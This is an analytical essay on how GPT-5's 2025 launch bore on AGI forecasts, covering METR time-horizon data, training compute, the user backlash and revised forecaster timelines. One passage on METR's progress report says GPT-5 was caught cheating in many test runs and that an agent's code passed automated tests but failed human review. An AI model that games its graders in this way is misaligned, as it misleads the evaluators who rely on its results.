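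The number measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long GPT-5 can work alone. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person does. METR also likens its timings to those of a new hire who knows nothing about the project. Someone familiar with the code would often be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues timed both groups on some of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

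The figure has two further limits as a guide to when AGI will arrive. First, horizons vary enormously between kinds of work, and METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. Second, a program marks the work, and it can pass code that a person would reject. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers the summer of GPT-5's launch, describes an AI agent whose code often passed all the automatic tests on a small set of real software tasks but very rarely passed review by a person. The report also says that METR caught GPT-5 cheating in many of its test runs. METR checks suspicious runs and corrects their scores, but a two-hour horizon on these tasks still falls well short of two hours of usable professional work.

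### Twenty-five times GPT-4, one and a half times o3

In January 2026, METR re-estimated its horizons on a newer suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which were eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the earlier suite. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose 55 per cent to 214 minutes. The estimate for o3 also rose, while the one for GPT-4 fell. METR attributes most of the changes in the estimates to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs.

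| | Original suite | Newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 | about 25 | about 61 |
| GPT-5 divided by o3 | about 1.5 | about 1.8 |

The 92-minute figure for o3 is the launch-time value, as a commenter recorded it on tdko's page on the forum LessWrong. In January, METR recalculated the times on the original suite as 94 minutes for o3 and 138 for GPT-5, which leaves the ratios almost unchanged.

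This table shows much of the dispute over GPT-5. People who compared it with GPT-4 saw a model that could handle tasks 25 times as long, while people who had been using o3 saw an increase of only half. Both ratios imply almost the same rate of progress. GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4, and a 25-fold increase is about 4.7 doublings, or one every 188 days. It came out 113 days after o3, and a 1.5-fold increase is a little under 0.6 of a doubling, or one every 197 days. METR's long-run doubling time on the original suite was 196 days, so GPT-5 was on trend compared with either model. The gain over o3 looked small mainly because o3 was less than four months old.

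The horizon grew faster on the newer suite, doubling about every 148 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and every 137 days between o3 and GPT-5. Both figures are again close to METR's own estimate, which is 131 days on that suite for all the models since 2023.

The comparison with o3 is fragile, however, because the two models were released so close together. If GPT-5's true horizon was 1.2 times o3's, the doubling time would be about 430 days, but if it was 1.8 times, the doubling time would be about 133 days. METR's uncertainty ranges on the newer suite overlap, at 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 74 to 201 for o3. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than those ranges suggest, since an unusually easy or hard set of tasks moves every model's estimate in the same direction. Even so, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon.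 A single launch four months after the previous one could not have shown whether there was a moderate slowdown.

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to about 20 per cent and had tended to lower those of weak models. GPT-5's 214-minute horizon predates the correction. If it fell by the full 20 per cent and GPT-4's stayed the same, GPT-5's horizon would be about 49 times as long as GPT-4's, rather than 61 times.

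In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range and GPT-5's was well above the top, so the 25-fold and 61-fold figures both include a range in which longer tasks were barely harder. The increase from o3 to GPT-5 lies entirely above that range.

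This weakens the headline multiple more than the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and the rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's published curve. They do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart.

### Was it as big a step as GPT-4?

Altman had predicted in March 2024 that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would equal the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Hardly any benchmark covers both steps, because on most tests where GPT-3 scored more than a trivial amount, models were near the maximum score before GPT-5 arrived. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, o4-mini had already reached 99 per cent. To compare the two steps, Epoch AI therefore used different tests for each, choosing ones that people in the field widely cited at the time and that the older model struggled with. It found dramatic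 gains both times.

METR's time horizon covers GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. On the original suite, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Epoch AI considers both increases consistent with the long-term trend. The second was smaller but took about 29 months rather than about 33, and the doubling time was a little over six months each time. On this measure Altman's forecast was roughly right, although most of the improvement over GPT-4 had reached the public through o1 and o3 before GPT-5 came out.

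Which of the two steps was larger depends on the task suite. METR never measured GPT-3 on the newer suite and uses its old value to draw the long-run trend. With that value and the newer suite's results for the other models, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shrinks to about 23-fold and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 grows to 61-fold. Neither suite supports a confident claim that one generation advanced further than the other, but both are evidence against the idea that progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had nearly stopped.

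Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in its benchmark comparison. It describes the choice of tests as difficult and subjective without a more thorough statistical analysis. The comparison also counts raw percentage points, so a rise from 50 to 55 per cent weighs as much as one from 90 to 95, which is arguably harder. For three of the tests, Epoch AI had no scores for the original GPT-4 and used later, improved versions, which understates the gain to GPT-5. The choice of tests probably overstates it. If analysts pick tests because the older model did badly on them, the newer one has a lot of room to improve, and a large gain is close to guaranteed. The time-horizon figures are better evidence because they use the same tasks for every model.

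### What GPT-5 could show about scaling

Epoch AI is uncertain about the exact numbers but thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It bases this on OpenAI's incentives. In its example, the reasoning techniques of late 2024 reach the same performance for about a ninth of the cost, so OpenAI could train a smaller model, spend more on post-training, and still beat GPT-4.5 at useful work such as coding and search.

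Applying the same techniques to GPT-4.5 could have produced an even better model, but Epoch AI argues that post-training at that scale was not ready. Post-training requires many experiments, each of which takes more time and compute on a larger model, and high-quality training data that developers have to design and collect. OpenAI had little time for either because Anthropic's models had been consistently ahead of its own at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

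This account is inferred from OpenAI's circumstances and covers only the final training run. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Even the final run is hard to define, because when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one.

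If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5's modest gain over o3 provides very little evidence about whether much larger pre-training runs still produce worthwhile gains, which GPT-4.5 came closer to testing. GPT-5 offers some support for the claim that adding compute to post-training improves models, but the evidence is unclear because OpenAI did not publish how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better data or methods.

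OpenAI's choice gives sceptics of scaling some support, since a company that expected a huge pre-training run to produce a leap would have paid for one. Post-training did offer the better return at the time, as Epoch AI agrees, but partly because OpenAI was starting from a tiny base. In Epoch AI's example, post-training costs $2 million, so tripling it costs far less than tripling a $200 million pre-training run. That advantage cannot last at the rate developers were increasing post-training compute. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has it growing tenfold every four months, which would take spending from $2 million to $200 million in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected that growth to slow within about a year and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

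The fact that GPT-5 was on trend in August 2025 is less reassuring to a forecaster than it sounds. Most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, so the time horizon had kept doubling without the hundredfold increases in compute behind earlier generations. GPT-5's scores fit two explanations. Progress may depend less on huge training runs than people had assumed, and the computing capacity companies were still building would then add to it. Or developers may have been drawing on a source of improvement that had needed little compute but would soon need much more.

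## How users, commentators and officials received it

Most people outside the field encountered GPT-5 in ChatGPT rather than through METR's chart. The router failed on the first day, and the model many of them preferred was gone from the menu. Over the next two weeks, articles often combined complaints about the product with arguments about the future of AI.

### The first two weeks

At least one bar chart in the launch presentation on Thursday 7 August showed a lower score with a taller bar, and critics called the graphics "chart crimes", according to Armstrong in *ChatGPT-5 launch took the shine off OpenAI*.

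The router failed the same day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman wrote that the router, or "autoswitcher", had been out of commission "for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Axios reports that some questions that needed the reasoning model never reached it. Users meanwhile collected GPT-5's mistakes. Calcalist's *AI plateau?* reports that GPT-5 counted three b's in "blueberry" and, given a picture of a five-legged zebra, replied that the picture was an optical illusion and that zebras have four legs.

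OpenAI also limited free users of GPT-5 to ten messages every five hours and Plus subscribers to 160 every three hours, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI's GPT-5*. It removed the older models from both groups' menus without warning, including GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, as Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

Users protested most loudly about losing GPT-4o. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* reports that more than 4,000 people signed a petition for its return within days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that accused OpenAI of "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history". The poster said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

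Altman gave way on Friday 8 August, promising to double the Plus limits, let Plus subscribers keep GPT-4o, and show users which model was answering them. He also took questions on Reddit that day. Published accounts date GPT-4o's return anywhere from that Friday to Tuesday 12 August, mainly because Altman promised it before OpenAI restored it. Subscribers got the model back through a "show legacy models" setting, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, and OpenAI raised the limit on reasoning requests to 3,000 a week. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

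### Complaints about the product and judgements of ability

MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) lists the main complaints: GPT-5 had less personality than GPT-4o, its replies were too short, users reached their usage limits too quickly, and it could not do some things the older models could. Only the last complaint is about ability. OpenAI could raise the limits by changing a setting, and a preference for GPT-4o's tone is unrelated to when AI will be able to do most cognitive work.

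Many users thought GPT-5 was worse at writing. When Altman asked on Reddit whether they thought so, they overwhelmingly said yes, and one compared the new model to a mathematics professor trying to be Emily Dickinson. These complaints were about ability, but benchmarks rarely test writing ability, and judgements of it depend heavily on taste.

GPT-5's ability also varied widely with its settings. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about using AI, pointed out that GPT-5 topped the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, at high reasoning effort but ranked below GPT-4.1 at minimal effort. He said that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that this could change within one conversation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

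Several experienced testers liked GPT-5. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, called the release "phenomenal", according to Lee of Understanding AI, who found GPT-5 the most capable model he had used. The TechTalks reviewer preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for reasoning and analysis, but thought the hype had distracted people from GPT-5's low price. The technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote in his 10 August newsletter that GPT-5 put OpenAI back at the top of the benchmarks but was not a step change.

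Lee and Evans agreed with many of the disappointed commentators that the advance was modest, and differed from them mainly on whether that was good news.

### What studies of the reaction found

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected about 668,000 posts from 20 Reddit forums. They used a language model to label posts about a single AI system as positive, negative or neutral, and compared periods of equal length before and after each release. After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative posts about OpenAI rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5, the worst result for any OpenAI release they studied. Complaints about removed features and forced upgrades rose sharply, as did complaints that performance had declined.

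The same data show why sentiment is a poor guide to capability. The only release with a worse result was DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model that alarmed American investors in January 2025 because it seemed so good. The share of negative posts rose 16 points, largely because heavy demand caused errors and downtime.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, counted 4,898 posts on the main ChatGPT forum from 7 to 14 August, several times the usual volume. About 27 per cent contained at least one of three complaints: anger at a version of the product, dissatisfaction at losing GPT-4o and control over the choice of model, or missing conversations. At least 30 per cent of those complaints involved emotional support or attachment. An earlier study they cite found that about 2 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship and social or emotional matters. People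 who relied on ChatGPT emotionally were therefore probably far more prominent in the protest than among its users.

Two smaller studies looked only at people protesting about GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 381 accounts. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model and 13 per cent described dependence on it for work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) coded 150 posts from 8 and 9 August and found attachment in 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones. Only six of the 150 mainly compared the models' performance. Both researchers searched for posts about GPT-4o, so their figures cannot show what most users thought of GPT-5.

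*Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025), which was not limited to the protest, found a much smaller change. Average sentiment in user comments fell from 0.479 to 0.435 after the release. The share of comments raising performance concerns grew from 11 to 13 per cent, while the share about capabilities fell slightly.

All these studies covered people who chose to post, while ChatGPT had about 700 million users. Armstrong thought most users would not care whether GPT-5 was any different. The only usage figures came from OpenAI. Altman told journalists over dinner the following week that business demand for the company's models had doubled since the release, according to Obsolete, which cautioned that the increase might not last.

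Traders in one prediction market bet on which company would have the best AI model at the end of August. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the winner would be the company with the highest text score at noon on 31 August on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. TechTalks reported that GPT-5 led every LMArena category at launch, but Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* records that Google won the market. The result is evidence that OpenAI did not have a commanding lead, but not that AI as a whole had slowed, since a rival's model took first place.

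### Marcus and the case against scaling

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, had argued for years that larger language models would not lead to AGI. He called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". On X he wrote that his work was "truly done" and that nobody with intellectual integrity could still believe that "pure scaling" would produce AGI.

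His argument rests on the claim that language models generalise poorly to problems unlike those in their training data, which he says explains why company after company had missed its target when trying to build a "GPT-5 level" model. In support, Calcalist cites a new study from Arizona, not yet peer-reviewed, in which researchers trained a model themselves and found that its step-by-step reasoning collapsed on problems outside its training data. GPT-5's low score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is consistent with the same weakness.

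The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in his post *GPT-5* that people were judging the model as if OpenAI had made it much larger. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute supports him. Marcus's argument is stronger for GPT-4.5, which was larger.

Marcus's argument is strong against anyone who expected AGI from ever-larger pre-training alone. By August 2025, however, OpenAI was getting much of its improvement from reinforcement learning, and most forecasters who expected AGI soon expected it from pre-training and reinforcement learning combined. Poor generalisation may still be a problem for them. Marcus's argument gives them a reason to think something is missing, but it does not indicate how long the missing part will take to find.

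Mowshowitz called the episode a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment". He argued that people had overestimated DeepSeek's R1 in January because of a misleadingly low reported cost, an attractive app and lucky timing. In his view, similar accidents led them to underestimate GPT-5 in August. Users ran into limits and a broken router, many judged the fast model instead of the reasoning one, and earlier releases had already delivered the most impressive gains. He conceded that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the release, and that the jump from GPT-4o and o3 to GPT-5 was smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

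The analogy is a good explanation of why first impressions were unreliable. Mollick's comparison and the studies of Reddit support it. But even if people had bad reasons for believing in a slowdown, there may still have been one, so the case for continued progress needs separate evidence.

### Was AI hitting a wall?

The week after the launch, the Financial Times brought the plateau argument to a wider audience with *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025). The question "suddenly sweeping through Silicon Valley", the reporters wrote, was whether current AI was as good as it would get. They argued that developers had used up the free text on the internet and were short of computing power and energy. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, told them that language models trained purely on text had entered a phase of diminishing returns, but he expected systems trained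 on video and other data to keep improving. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the mood to the 1980s, when investors abandoned an earlier generation of AI that was not making money.

The article's comparison of chip counts is misleading. It cites estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, compared with several thousand for GPT-4, which suggests that a vast training run produced little improvement. Chip counts do not show how long OpenAI used the chips or for which model, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

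The article also quotes Altman as saying that chatbots like ChatGPT are "not going to get much better". Mowshowitz took this to mean that ordinary conversation leaves little room for improvement. Altman also said that the underlying models were "still getting better at a rapid rate", which supports this reading.

Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton University, supplied the article's best new evidence. His team had tested leading models on scientific research, web tasks, coding and customer service, and found GPT-5 consistently mid-tier, though cheap and fast. Mowshowitz replied that Kapoor must have been describing the routed version for ordinary users, but neither piece establishes that. If Kapoor's results hold for the reasoning model, they count against the claim that GPT-5 was the best model available. They are weaker evidence of a plateau, because other companies' models did better.

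Kapoor also noted that OpenAI and its competitors had begun placing engineers inside client companies, and argued that they would not do this if they thought they were close to automating all human work. This is fair evidence about what the companies expected over the next year or two. But Mowshowitz answered, roughly, that a company expecting AGI in five years would still want customers in the meantime.

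### Progress over a year, and at different prices

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that leading models had improved more between April 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo was current, and April 2025, when o3 came out, than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He added that people who saw a slowdown in GPT-5 were "fooling themselves".

METR's time horizons support Ball more clearly on speed than on size. On the original suite, o3's horizon was about 17 times that of the first GPT-4, while GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. On the newer suite, o3's was about 35 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 23 times GPT-3's. The o3 ratios probably favor Ball slightly, because his comparison starts from GPT-4 Turbo, a later model than the GPT-4 used here. But his comparison covers only 12 months, whereas GPT-4 came out about 33 months after GPT-3. At that earlier pace, the horizon would have grown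 a little under fourfold in a year. Progress therefore sped up unless GPT-4 Turbo's horizon on the original suite was at least about 25 minutes, nearly five times GPT-4's.

However, Ball's comparison ends four months before GPT-5. It is strong evidence against the complaint that OpenAI had achieved little since GPT-4, but it cannot show whether progress slowed after o3. Lee wrote that reasoning models had produced no big jump for about six months, so they too might be reaching diminishing returns, though it was hard to know. One of OpenAI's own tests is consistent with this. According to TechTalks, GPT-5 solved 2 per cent of a set of research and engineering problems that had held up the company's staff, the same as o3. METR's horizons show a gain over o3, but the two releases were too close together to settle the matter.

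Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, explained why observers could see such different rates of progress. In a response that Mowshowitz summarises, he said that AI improves steadily at any given speed and price, but that the improvement looks faster in models that take longer and cost more. People who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5's fast model saw the least improvement. Users of the reasoning model saw more, GPT-5 Pro subscribers saw more still, and OpenAI's staff could use internal models.

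This explains much of the disagreement, including Mollick's observation. It also means that the fastest progress is the hardest for outsiders to check, since they have to rely on a company's own account of what its internal models can do. A forecaster can still test part of the claim by comparing what the same budget buys. By Obsolete's figures, processing a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5, so a user with a fixed budget got a far better model and could process about eleven times as many tokens.

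The Financial Times article also quoted Brundage as saying that people would naturally focus more on applications than on AGI. He complained that it had at first left out his next sentence, that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly". The newspaper later added it, and Obsolete criticised the paper for not marking the change as a correction.

### Academic commentary

In *GPT-5*, a University of Edinburgh piece first published on 11 August, the computer scientist Michael Rovatsos argued that the router was the model's main technical innovation. He speculated that GPT-5 Thinking might simply query existing models repeatedly until they gave better answers. If so, he wrote, OpenAI might be admitting that language models could not improve much further.

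A simpler explanation for the router is that reasoning costs more than a quick answer and OpenAI was short of computing power. Altman said the company could have built another giant model but would then have had to disappoint many people who wanted to use it. A company with a much better model would have had even more reason to send easy questions to a cheap one. The router is therefore weak evidence of how far language models can improve.

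Others compared successive generations of models. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that improvements were slowing and were "not as dramatic as those first couple of releases". New Scientist reported that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had gained less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, the reporter, Alex Wilkins, named two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent, GPT-4 scored 86 and GPT-5 only a few points more. On HumanEval, a coding test, the scores were 0, 67 and 93.4 per cent. No model could have repeated GPT-4's gain on either test, because GPT-4 had left only 14 points to gain on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval.

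### How people used the launch in Washington

On 9 August, two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". He described a "Goldilocks" market in which several companies competed closely and people still directed what AI did. Soon afterwards, Trump struck a deal that let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, and said he might also allow sales of a modified version of the more powerful Blackwell.

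The Financial Times connected these events, reporting analysts' view that, with AGI "no longer considered a risk", Washington had turned to making American chips and models dominant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told the paper that the change probably reflected a different view of how likely a sudden AI take-off was. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that "tons of people who barely use AI" in Washington were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed, though he did not think it had.

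Mowshowitz agreed that the belief was spreading but denied that it had caused the policies. He pointed out that the administration had made its chip agreement with the United Arab Emirates before GPT-5 came out, and that Sacks had long described the AI race in terms of market share. The H20 decision also fits his account, because Nvidia had announced in mid-July that the government would license the sales again.

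His timing argument holds for policies the administration had already chosen, but it does not rule out that the launch made those policies easier to defend or harder to reverse. Mowshowitz himself feared this, and worried that officials might come to ignore the possibility of AGI altogether.

By contrast, Said Kaymakci, a consultant, used the launch to argue for regulation. His Bloomberg Government article, *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025), called for independent audits and a federal AI safety board with the power to recall dangerous systems. He argued that a plateau would mean Altman had misled investors, while real progress towards AGI would be in the hands of a company that could not manage a product launch. His conclusion therefore did not depend on whether GPT-5 showed progress or a plateau. He also criticised Altman for claiming to be "scared" of GPT-5's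 capabilities, but headlines had taken that quotation out of context.

### Investors

Investors mostly carried on as before. When the Financial Times article came out, Nvidia was worth $4.4 trillion, close to its record, after rising by about a quarter in three months. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, had gained more than 50 per cent in a month, and there was talk of valuing OpenAI at $500 billion. By contrast, DeepSeek's R1 had triggered a sell-off of about a trillion dollars in technology shares in January.

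Mowshowitz read the calm as a hint that investors had judged GPT-5 more sensibly than the press had. Share prices are weak evidence for this, however. Most of Nvidia's gain came before the launch, and the prospect of renewed H20 sales gave investors another reason to buy. SoftBank's shares rose about 10 per cent on 8 August, the day after the launch, but the company had also just published its results. Share prices also reflect expected profits, which do not require AGI. According to Heikkilä and colleagues, investors cared more about ChatGPT's growth, which had taken OpenAI's annual recurring revenue to $12 billion, than about imminent AGI.

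On 18 August, Advisor Perspectives' *Is AI Winter Upon Us* (2025) called GPT-5 a "tiny" step towards AGI and revisited a prediction from the start of the year that 2025 would bring an "AI winter". The columnist used the term to mean a slowdown in tangible progress, and expressly did not predict a fall in investment.

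## Forecasters who published revised dates

A few forecasters published dates or probabilities for AGI before GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025 and again afterwards, so their forecasts can be compared.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave the most detailed account of a revised forecast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published on 20 August 2025, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 per cent to about 15, and by the start of 2033 from about 50 per cent to 45. The earlier figures were his views in January 2025, so it is unclear how much he had already changed his mind before GPT-5 came out.

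### What Greenblatt expected from GPT-5

Shortly before the launch, Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?* that when OpenAI announced o3, he had seen good reasons to expect a year of fast progress. Developers were still spending little compute on reinforcement learning and could increase it quickly. OpenAI had perhaps not tried hard to train its models on agentic software engineering, meaning programming tasks that a model works through in many steps on its own. The disappointing large pre-training runs might have gone wrong by accident, in which case better ones would follow.

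Several months of releases had already weakened this view. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did somewhat worse than it implied, and no company had released a model that pre-training had made much better. OpenAI had released nothing much better than o3 at software. Greenblatt had also come to think that OpenAI had trained o3 on software tasks more than he first believed, and that the returns "weren't that big".

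His median forecast for GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2.75 hours. He started from o3's 1.5 hours and the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, in which horizons doubled every four months. He expected GPT-5 about four months after o3, which implied three hours, and he lowered that slightly because of some early reports about the model and doubts about METR's longer tasks.

He also wrote down what would change his mind. Performance equivalent to a horizon above six hours, two doublings beyond o3, would mean that 2025 had been a fast year after all, and he would expect the pace to continue. A result below the trend would be strong evidence that reinforcement learning on software tasks was not about to speed up progress overall. He warned that a shortfall would be harder to recognise than a leap, because a two-hour horizon is hard to tell from a three-hour one.

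METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, 17 per cent below Greenblatt's median, or about one month of progress at a four-month doubling time. A reader replying to his post noted that excluding spurious failures raised the estimate to 2 hours 41 minutes, almost exactly what he had predicted. GPT-5 was therefore at most slightly disappointing by his own forecast, and the result gave him little reason to revise it.

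He revised anyway because he suspected he was overdue. In the same post, he worried that he was still working from "cached beliefs" and that the evidence from 2025 should already have led him to lower his near-term probabilities further. He had planned to reassess two to six weeks after GPT-5 came out and published his new numbers after 13 days, though most of his reasons for revising predated the launch.

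### Why he lowered his probabilities

In August Greenblatt compared progress in 2025 with a fast scenario he had once found plausible, in which the best model would by then have had a 50% time horizon of about eight hours. GPT-5's was less than a third of that. He put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer history, so progress had sped up by perhaps half. But he thought the figures also fitted a single jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to roughly the old rate. The doubling time between o3 and GPT-5 was about 197 days, which weakly supports that reading. He expected a doubling time of 170 days over the next two years.

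He thought it mattered that developers had by then tried the things that might have produced a leap. They had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, and he counted GPT-5 among several training runs "much bigger than GPT-4". But if Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, 2025 was a weaker test of large runs than he assumed. His point about reinforcement learning does not depend on the size of GPT-5's training run.

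His lower figure for 2029 depends on a series of steps, and a delay at any of them would mean missing that year. He gave only about a 25 per cent chance that by the start of 2028 an AI system would complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time. He expected it to take substantially more than a year to get from there to automating all research engineering (the programming side of AI research), even with AI speeding up the work. Automating the rest of AI research might take another three to 18 months.

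By his figures, he moved ten percentage points of probability out of the years before 2029, five to the period from 2029 to the end of 2032 and five to 2033 or later. His median therefore moved from about the start of 2033 to some time after it. The revision greatly changes how seriously to take the next three years but moves the expected date only a little.

He also thought there was a reasonable case that steady progress should raise the probability for 2033. If AI had been approaching the top of an S-shaped curve since GPT-4, horizons would have stopped growing at their old rate, and they had not. But he judged that this did not outweigh the absence of the unusually fast progress he had thought possible.

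### The arithmetic behind his dates

Greenblatt's dates come from extending METR's trend. The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target horizon to the current one, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time until the target is reached. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, and a month of work is about 173.

| | Two-week task, 50% success | One-month task, 80% success |
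|---|---|---|
| Target | 4,800 minutes | about 10,400 minutes |
| GPT-5 in August 2025 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Target divided by GPT-5's horizon | 35 | 416 |
| Doublings needed | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| Wait at 170 days per doubling | 2.4 years | about 4 years |
| Date | Start of 2028 | August 2029 |

The date when horizons reach one month is sensitive to the doubling time. At the 2025 rate of 135 days, it would be October 2028, and at the historical 210 days, it would be August 2030. Horizons would have to double about every 100 days to reach one month by the start of 2028. Greenblatt gives 96 days, and the difference probably comes from rounding.

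He did not add up his estimates for the whole chain, but doing so gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033. His median for the gap between month-long tasks and automated research engineering was about two years, which leads to August 2031, and the last step adds the rest. The total looks slightly too early for someone who gave only 45 per cent by the start of 2033. He probably gave the explanation the following spring. When each step could take a very long time, the median of the total is later than the sum of the medians, because a delay at any step delays everything after it.

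He was not very confident about extending a trend for four years. He expected growth in compute to slow towards the end of the period, and thought horizons might by then be growing faster than exponentially. METR's tasks were too short to measure horizons much beyond eight hours, so measuring a one-month horizon would require a test that nobody had built.

### Whether he over-read one release

One reader of the Redwood Research post asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into a single model. The reader suggested that OpenAI, rather than trying to release the most impressive model it could, might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest possible model, undercut Anthropic on price, and avoid alarming the public while it developed something better.

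Part of this objection is plausible, given Epoch AI's account of GPT-5's training and the stronger mathematics model that OpenAI was holding back. It is less convincing as an objection to the size of Greenblatt's revision, because most of his evidence came from other models, including Anthropic's, and he had described it before GPT-5 was released. GPT-5 mattered because it was the last major release that could have brought 2025 back in line with the fast scenario. If it had shown a time horizon of six hours, he presumably would not have lowered his numbers.

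Greenblatt's reliance on METR is a more serious weakness. Several commenters on the LessWrong copy of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* made this point. One called METR's work the best data available for extrapolation but warned that it was a single dataset and might not imply what people thought it did. Another noted that uncertainty about what a horizon means in practice could also shorten timelines, since models with an 80% horizon of less than a month might already speed up AI research enormously if they ran many small experiments in parallel. That would undermine the step in Greenblatt's argument that makes the one-month task so important.

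Others disputed the exponential trend itself. One commenter argued that people complete long projects as a series of short tasks, so a team of AI agents that handled short tasks reliably might suddenly become capable of much longer ones. Someone replied that being able to do the parts of a job does not imply knowing what the parts are. Another commenter thought later doublings would be easier in one respect but harder in another, since a model learning eight-month tasks might need more than two months to finish one attempt. This commenter left open which effect was stronger, and no data from August 2025 could have settled it.

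### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and quickly become far more capable than people. They work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. They define AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter standard than many others use.

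AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI by date. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. He gave the end of 2029 in August 2025, "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" in November, and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's median was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July, 2035 in November, and January 2035 in January 2026.

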